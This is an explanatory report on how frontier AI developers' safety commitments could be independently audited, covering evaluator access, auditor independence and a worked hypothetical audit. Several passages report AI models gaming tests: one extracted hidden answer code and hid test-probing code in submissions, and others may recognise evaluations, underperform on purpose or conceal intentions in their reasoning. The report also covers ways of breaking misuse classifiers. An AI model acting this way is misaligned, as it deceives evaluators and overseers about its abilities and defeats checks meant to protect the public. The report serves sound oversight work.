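Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. Under the reformed system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant.

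If the firms had filed false reports because they did not know how to measure pollution, they would have made the same mistakes at both groups of factories. The comparison also rules out that the reform seemed to work only because it attracted better firms.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise when the payments started. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still file a false report if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do little if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the work.

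The Illinois law adopts none of these changes and leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's auditors were subject to stricter rules on qualifications and rotation than Illinois will impose, but still misreported on a large scale.

An auditor's skill still matters. The audit firms in Gujarat already had people who could measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to do it honestly. An accountant who cannot judge a capability test may reach the wrong conclusion about it, even if they are fully independent.

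#### Pollution can be re-measured

The re-checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place, by the same method, usually within a couple of weeks. Parts of a framework audit can be re-checked in a similar way. For example, a second auditor can look up the date of an approval or confirm from system logs that a monitoring tool was running.

A model's hidden abilities are much harder to re-check. If a second evaluator gets a higher score from the model, the first score was too low. But if both get the same low score, the model may lack the ability, or both evaluators may have failed to draw it out.

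One way around this is to create a case where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could adapt this by giving evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden ability and recording who finds it. This would test skill as well as honesty, although an evaluator who finds planted abilities might still miss one that arose by itself in training.

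Scale is another difference. Each audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 factories a year, so the regulator could build a record of the team's accuracy fairly quickly. A framework auditor might have one or two clients, so it could take years to distinguish a careless auditor from an unlucky one.

Penalties differ too. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once, so an honest report could cost a factory a great deal. The fines in Illinois are small for a leading developer, so honest audits might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'.

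### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of the danger of auditors depending on their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid agencies to rate how safe those investments were. In an opinion article, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl writes that if an analyst refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for inflated ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

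Research on credit rating agencies suggests that business interests can affect judgement. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

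Griffin and Tang's result resembles the one from Gujarat, because the agency evidently had people who could judge the risk. But neither study was an experiment, and analysts may have had other reasons for disagreeing.

Firms such as Accenture, which does a lot of other business with the developer it evaluates, may have a conflict of interest similar to that of credit rating agencies. The problem could be harder to detect in AI. Inflated credit ratings eventually come to light because bad loans default in large numbers, but catastrophes are rare, so an auditor could be too generous to a developer for many years without anything happening to reveal it.

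### When companies decide whether a rule applies

Even an honest and capable auditor can achieve little if the company decides what the audit covers. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its tool meets that description.

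For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool was not covered, and an outsider could not tell which.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though these were not proven violations. The review concerned a regulator instead of an auditor, but it shows that two reviewers can reach different results from the same companies.

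Frontier developers can similarly dispute which models their frameworks cover. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit for lying, it said the limit did not apply to that model. An auditor should therefore start with a list of every model the developer trained or released during the audit period, and ask the developer to explain why it excludes any of them from its framework.

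The European Union's Digital Services Act raises the related problem of vague standards. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and the first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them by Big Four firms. Auditors must assess, among other things, whether platforms took "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society. This legal standard is about as hard to test as OpenAI's promise of "robust and effective safeguards", though it has the advantage that platforms cannot rewrite it.

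### The dispute over competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments should set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for a similar system. Fathom argues mainly that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. If several licensed verifiers compete, they have a reason to improve their methods, and lawmakers don't have to choose one method and keep it for years.

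Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act for taking this approach and for letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails. It also asked for one major change, which would give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Scholl expects competition to have the opposite effect. Developers would look for the fastest and cheapest verifier that met the government's minimum, and verifiers would have to oblige them or lose business. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. He also points out that the rating agencies had government approval, so a licence alone does not guarantee good work.

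Scholl also does not expect punishment to keep verifiers honest. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator could penalise a developer without giving up the fees that developer pays. Scholl says Fathom's version leaves out that power.

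Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat trial suggests a way to keep some of that competition. In the second year, auditors competed on accuracy for higher pay, and the factories had no say in who earned it. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

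A regulator could do something similar for AI by assigning verifiers itself and giving more work to those whose findings held up. This would be practical for findings about records, safeguards that a second team can attack, and abilities deliberately planted in a model. It would be much less practical for overall judgements of catastrophic risk, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

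Fathom is probably right that a law should not fix the testing methods, but Scholl has the stronger argument about who should choose the verifier. The evidence from Gujarat and the factory audits supports him, and threatening to revoke a licence only works if someone discovers the bad work in time.

### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

A government could also do some of the auditing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors tended to do more where there were many products or companies to check and the potential harm was smaller, as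 with radio devices and company accounts.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to frontier AI. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. Private firms, under public oversight, would handle governance audits, most security audits, and simpler tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Most of a compliance audit would count as governance, so an accounting firm could do that part. The government would handle disputes over whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

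The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the nine regimes work. They assume that a regime is likely to be effective if its auditors suit the risks and the market, and they reason from what governments already do. But governments may have taken over nuclear audits for political reasons, and a different arrangement might have worked as well.

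Public auditing would also need far more people than governments now have for it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of audit staff, many of them technical. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products such as medical devices, more than 70% of audit team members are technical specialists.

In several industries, including aviation and the life sciences, public bodies used what they learned from their access to companies to write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over more of the work. Illinois is instead starting with private auditors, before there are technical standards for them to apply.

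## Getting access to evidence inside the company

Even a skilled, independent auditor can do little without seeing what the developer did. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a right of access, but it is only a proposal, so for now developers largely decide what to show them when negotiating the contract.

### The evidence and how far to trust it

Auditors generally trust evidence they produce themselves more than evidence the client provides. They also trust a record made at the time of a decision more than someone's later memory of it.

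| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | What staff were supposed to do, and from what date | Staff may not have followed them |
| Decision records, such as approvals and minutes | Who approved a release, when, and on what grounds | The writers may have left out objections |
| Test logs | Which version of a model the developer tested, how, and how many times | The developer may hand over only the favourable runs |
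| Model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | Whether the auditor gets the same test results as the developer | The version may differ from the one in use |
| Monitoring data | Whether safeguards were running, what they flagged, and how staff responded | If there are no alerts, the monitor may have missed the behaviour |
| Staff interviews | How the work is done in practice, and which other records exist | People forget, and may fear for their jobs |

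An auditor who sees only documents can check whether they are consistent but not whether they are true. Suppose a framework requires tests on the final version of a model, and a signed report records that the model passed on May 3. The test logs might show that the team tested an April checkpoint and then trained the model for three more weeks. An auditor who had only the report would mark the commitment as met.

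A company can still give reviewers much more than its published documents without opening its systems to them. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But Anthropic wrote the answers, and a reviewer working this way can't easily find out about a log that nobody mentions.

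Access to the model itself also varies. An evaluator with "black-box" access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box methods justify more confidence in a claim that a model is safe, because they help explain why the model behaved as it did.

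### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which relate an auditor's access and time to how confident a reader can be in the result.

| Level | Time | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
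| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls the costs loose estimates, and the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. Some of its many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the scale.

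At AAL-1, the auditor tests a single AI system with black-box access. They can try several versions of the model and switch its safety filters on and off. They also receive a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The findings soon go out of date, and they justify little confidence in the company as a whole because the auditor takes its statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

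At AAL-2, the auditor sees part of the internal workings of the most important systems. They also get samples of training and testing logs, decision records and information on past incidents, and they interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed. Such an audit can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, at least in the areas the auditor samples. It could still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

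At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision, has white-box access to every model, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also checks how the company uses its computing power. If known projects account for only 80% of that use, the auditor asks what the other 20% was for. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, and readers can regard its conclusions as highly likely to be true. Even so, the paper advises against relying on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high and the reader believes the company would take any chance to cheat.

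AAL-4 is meant to work even if a company actively tries to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check the hardware itself and use logs that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare the confidence required to what an arms control treaty needs, and suggest that a future agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today.

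They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that "most advanced" could, for example, mean any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available.

AAL-1 seems too low for a compliance audit, because an auditor at that level can't detect differences between documents and practice. An AAL-2 conclusion can be very close to what a compliance audit is meant to establish. In one of the paper's examples, the auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

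Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields. They recommend that an independent body settle disputes. In practice, an auditor who can't see the logs for a promised test should not report that the developer ran it.

### METR and Redwood's three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried out a form of deep access at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to the broadcaster CNA. Escorts accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

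The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some previous evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose its redactions. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

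UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that the pilot did not aim for full public transparency about the monitoring system. Its terms were reasonable for finding and fixing weaknesses quickly, but they would be poor for a compliance audit, because an outside reader couldn't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

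On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It said they would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes the details of each assignment:

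- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing its scope.
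- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check how models behave after training. Both intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses the staff Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

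Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it in writing. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could explain that the refusal limited its conclusions.

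This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and an auditor should look for a second source anyway. But it works badly for claims about events that leave no record, such as a manager telling staff not to write down a concern.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. On this point, its terms are better than those of the summer pilot.

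#### How this compares with Altman's pledge

Critics say the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

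OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says these assessors are getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims.

Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. One is a researcher the company dismissed, and Mother Jones's parent company is suing it. But the critics are still right about the pledge, because an employee would not normally need approval to speak to each colleague. Even so, the assessments aren't worthless. Nathan Calvin of Encode calls the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step towards broader ones.

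The more serious gap for a framework audit is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four publish excellent reports, OpenAI will still need a separate compliance audit.

### Anthropic's access for METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic's models are built, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share those model details after an internal review if the stakes justify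 it.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic has also encouraged staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

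These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has created three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
3. They have employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. For now, Accenture's evaluators also have more limited access and publication rights than METR.

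METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for an auditor than any OpenAI has announced. They still fall short of AAL-3, because part of every model is off limits and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would use most of its capacity to keep up with internal documents. He works for a security vendor, so he may favour larger audits, but six people is a small team for that amount of reading.

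Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator with access this deep could take their secrets to a rival. Anthropic's arrangement keeps the six apart from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company in either direction. The wait protects the company's secrets and makes evaluators less likely to go easy on a company they hope to join.

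### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews depend on employees feeling safe enough to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

OpenAI said the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that its investigation had found misconduct beyond what the researchers described, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it remained committed to embedded assessors. It did not publicly explain what each person had done.

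Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports on an open letter in which the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely.

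An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. If the researchers leaked secrets, OpenAI had grounds to act. But employees who don't know what the researchers did can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe, so the cautious choice is to say very little.

An auditor should therefore settle the rules before the first interview. The developer should give staff written permission to discuss named subjects and types of document, and confirm that it won't punish anyone for answering within those limits. The auditor should choose at least some of the interviewees and speak to them without a manager present. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. If people refuse to talk, the auditor should record how many and in which teams, because a safety team's refusal to talk is a warning sign even if nobody explains it.

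### Knowing what to ask for

Access is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to request. Suppose an accountant asks for evidence that a developer tested a model for hacking ability, and the developer sends an accurate report with a final score. A specialist would also ask for the transcripts of the model's attempts, a list of the tools it had, the results from earlier checkpoints and any runs the team discarded. These might show that the model did much better in a run that the report left out. The accountant would miss that run even though the developer never refused a request.

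The reverse is also true, because a specialist with only the published report can list the right records but can't examine them.

An even bigger danger is that auditors will examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tend to look at what is easiest to see rather than what carries the most risk. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous model used only by staff.

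Even experts can be given more material than they have time to review. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones.

A generalist firm can reduce these problems by hiring a specialist before it signs the contract, because the contract sets the terms of access. The specialist can list the records to request, and the developer can supply an inventory of its models and logs, including how long it keeps each log. Without those retention periods, the auditor may find in December that the developer has routinely deleted January's monitoring data. The auditor should then pick the samples and ask every interviewee which records would confirm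 or contradict their account, since employees often know about logs that an outsider wouldn't think to request.

### When to rely on the company's own auditors

A company's internal audit department can save an outside auditor a lot of time, because it already knows where the records are. ISAE 3000 lets outside auditors use the department's work, but they must evaluate whether its position in the company and its procedures support its objectivity, whether it is competent, whether it works systematically and checks the quality of its own work, and whether the specific work they want to use is adequate for the audit.

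A department that reports to the board is easier to trust than one that reports to the executive who approves releases. The outside auditor should also ask whether executives can remove the department's findings and what happened after its last unfavourable one.

If the answers are good, the outside auditor can rely on internal audit for routine facts, such as whether every release has a dated approval, but should repeat part of the work. For instance, if internal auditors checked 40 approvals, the outside auditor might choose eight and check them against the original records. If one of the eight was wrong, the outside auditor would have to find out why before relying on the other 32.

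Relying on the work of a company's internal auditors is much harder to justify when a conclusion depends on judgement, such as whether a test revealed everything a model could do. The internal auditors may also lack AI expertise, so a generalist should take these questions to an outside specialist instead of accepting the company's work.

Technical teams also review their company's safety arguments, and their reports can be valuable evidence. For its 2025 review, METR received an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. An auditor should ask for drafts like this because they may contain objections that the final version leaves out. But internal reviewers work for the company and may depend on it for salary and shares. The auditor should use their review to find weak points in the company's argument, then check those points independently.

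## Testing compliance with and without specialist knowledge

The audit that follows is an illustration. Larkfield, the developer in it, does not exist, but its safety framework makes promises of the kind that real developers publish. An accounting firm with no experience of frontier AI has to check a year of Larkfield's conduct against four of them:

1. The safety committee approves every release in writing before launch.
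2. Before release, Larkfield's tests draw out the model's full capability.
3. Larkfield's safeguards resist determined misuse.
4. The catastrophic risk that remains at release is acceptable.

Larkfield gives the audit firm every record it requests and answers its questions honestly, so any mistake in the audit comes from what the firm's staff do not know. Larkfield has also defined the vaguer terms in its safety framework as far as it can, though it could not specify how much risk is "acceptable".

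### The committee approved every release

Larkfield counts a new model, a new version or wider access to an existing model as a release, and its deployment system logged 600 releases during the year. The accountants collect the committee's rules, its list of members, the signed approvals and the log of when each release went live. They look for an approval to match each release in the log, because starting from the approvals would miss any release that nobody approved.

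Accountants do this kind of work well, but they would miss a change made in June, when an engineer raised the time the model may spend on a single task from ten minutes to eight hours. The system logged this as a settings change, so it is not among the 600 releases, and the committee never discussed it. But with eight hours, the model may be able to finish an attack that it could not finish in ten minutes.

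Someone who had tested AI agents would ask which changes can make a deployed model more capable without creating a release record. Once the accountants have that question, they can get the log of settings changes and compare it with the committee's minutes themselves.

### How many records are enough

The accountants do not have time to read 600 approvals closely, so they pick some at random. If a share p of the approvals is faulty and the accountants recognise every fault they see, the chance that n approvals all look clean is (1 − p)^n. With 5% faulty, that chance is 5.1% for 58 approvals and 4.8% for 59. A sample of 59 with no exceptions therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the approvals are faulty. In other words, if 5% or more were faulty, fewer than one sample in 20 would come back clean. (The formula is for a very large set of records. With only 600, slightly fewer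 would do.)

If the accountants recognise only a share r of the faults they see, the chance that they find none in a sample of n items becomes (1 − rp)^n, where p is the share of items that are faulty. They then need a larger sample to reach the same confidence.

| Share of faults the auditor recognises | Chance of a clean sample if 5% of records are faulty | Clean records needed for 95% confidence |
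|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95^n | 59 |
| Half | 0.975^n | 119 |
| One in four | 0.9875^n | 239 |
| One in ten | 0.995^n | 598 |
| None | 1 | No number is enough |

Missing signatures belong in the top row of the table. Faults in the design of a capability test belong further down, although nobody seems to have measured how many of them an accountant would recognise. If an accountant recognises one in four and the firm still checks only 59 test reports, a clean result rules out only fault rates of about 20% or more. If 5% of the reports are faulty, the firm has a 48% chance of finding nothing wrong.

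These calculations assume that the auditor draws each record at random from the whole list, because 59 approvals from one quiet month could all be fine while those from a busy month are not. They also assume that the auditor's chance of recognising one fault is independent of whether they recognise the others. This is much less plausible, because people who do not know that a setting matters will miss every fault of that kind. If there are four kinds of fault and the accountants always recognise one kind and never the other three, their 239 clean records support a conclusion about all faults only if the four kinds are equally common. Otherwise, the accountants have learned only that the kind they recognise is rare.

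Test reports can also share a single fault. If Larkfield runs every test through software that cuts the model off too early, every report understates what the model can do. An accountant could read all 600 reports without noticing this fault, which a specialist might find in the first one.

### The tests drew out the model's full capability

For the second promise, the accountants collect the test plan, the dated reports, the logs behind the scores and the head of testing's approval. Larkfield has said it will add safeguards if a model's time horizon on METR's measure (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) exceeds 50 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the hours are how long the task takes a human, not how long the model can keep running.

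Larkfield reports 11.3 hours for its latest model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The accountants find the same figures in the logs, see that the whole interval is below 50 hours, and mark the promise as kept.

#### Three results for one model

Larkfield is invented, but the figures are those METR (2026) published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating means improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass.

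| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The results differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

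Both of the simpler scoring rules can misjudge a model that stole an answer. Scoring the attempt as a failure may hide an ability to do the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. The first mistake is worse in a test of dangerous capabilities, because the developer may then release the model without safeguards it needs.

A developer could quote any of the three figures in a report that looked complete. "11.3 hours, using the evaluator's standard method" would put the model well below Larkfield's threshold. "71 hours, after excluding invalid attempts" would sound at least as careful and put it above. "Over 270 hours", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converts to nearly seven working weeks, would suggest an extraordinary advance. Readers would not learn of this problem from the confidence interval,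 since each interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule and omits the effect of choosing a different rule.

METR published all three but considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and believed from these that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. It also concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about several kinds of evidence, and an accountant who traced the 11.3 to its source would have checked only one of them.

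A specialist auditing Larkfield would ask how often the model broke the rules and what the result would be under each scoring method. The accountants could ask this too if told to, but they would still need help to read the transcripts and decide which attempts were cheating. This problem is unlikely to go away. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

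#### Models that recognise a test

Test results show an auditor how a model behaves in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way during tests. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, for instance because the files are unusually tidy or the task comes with an obvious scoring program. A model that detects a test could perform below its ability or behave better than it would with real users. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because the model can detect them just as easily.

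METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes, and that its models might have stronger hidden abilities.

Evaluators can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it determine that the model was unlikely to be doing this. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing the chain of thought works only while models write down what they are really doing. If developers penalise bad intentions in the chain of thought during training, the model may learn to conceal them. So a specialist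 would ask Larkfield whether it had trained its model this way, a question few accountants would think of.

Specialists may also interpret the same incident records differently from non-specialists. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If Larkfield's incidents fell from 40 one year to five the next, an accountant would normally record an improvement.

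### The safeguards resist determined misuse

Larkfield's safeguards include a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The accountants collect the classifier's settings on each release date, its logs, and a report from testers Larkfield hired to attack the classifier. They confirm that the classifier was on, that the testers worked the 200 hours they charged for, and that Larkfield fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

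These checks can catch serious failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If some requests never reached the classifier, an accountant with no knowledge of biology might have discovered the gap by comparing the number of requests users sent with the number the classifier screened. If the classifier screened everything but failed to recognise certain dangerous questions, only someone who knew the subject would have noticed.

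At Larkfield, the accountants would miss a weakness in the testers' method. The testers spent all 200 hours typing requests by hand, in English, one conversation at a time. A determined attacker could automate the attempts, or split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over many accounts. The testers' report contains nothing false, but nobody has tried the kind of attack that the promise is about.

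A specialist would ask what the most capable attacker on Larkfield's own list of threats would do, and whether anyone with similar skill, time and money had tried it. The specialist could then try the attack. The number of hours spent testing is a poor guide, since the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten to break the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. A successful attack is strong evidence that Larkfield has broken its promise, and the accountants can understand that result without knowing how the attack works. A failed attack is weaker evidence in Larkfield's favour, because a better attacker might succeed.

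### The remaining risk is acceptable

Larkfield's last promise depends on an argument. Its staff have written a risk report concluding that the remaining danger is very low, and the committee has accepted it. The accountants can check that the report's figures match their sources and that the committee met and voted. They can also list every weakness the staff admit in the report and ask which conclusion each one changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic effectively concedes an objection at several points in its August report but keeps its conclusion anyway, a problem that a careful reader from any profession might spot.

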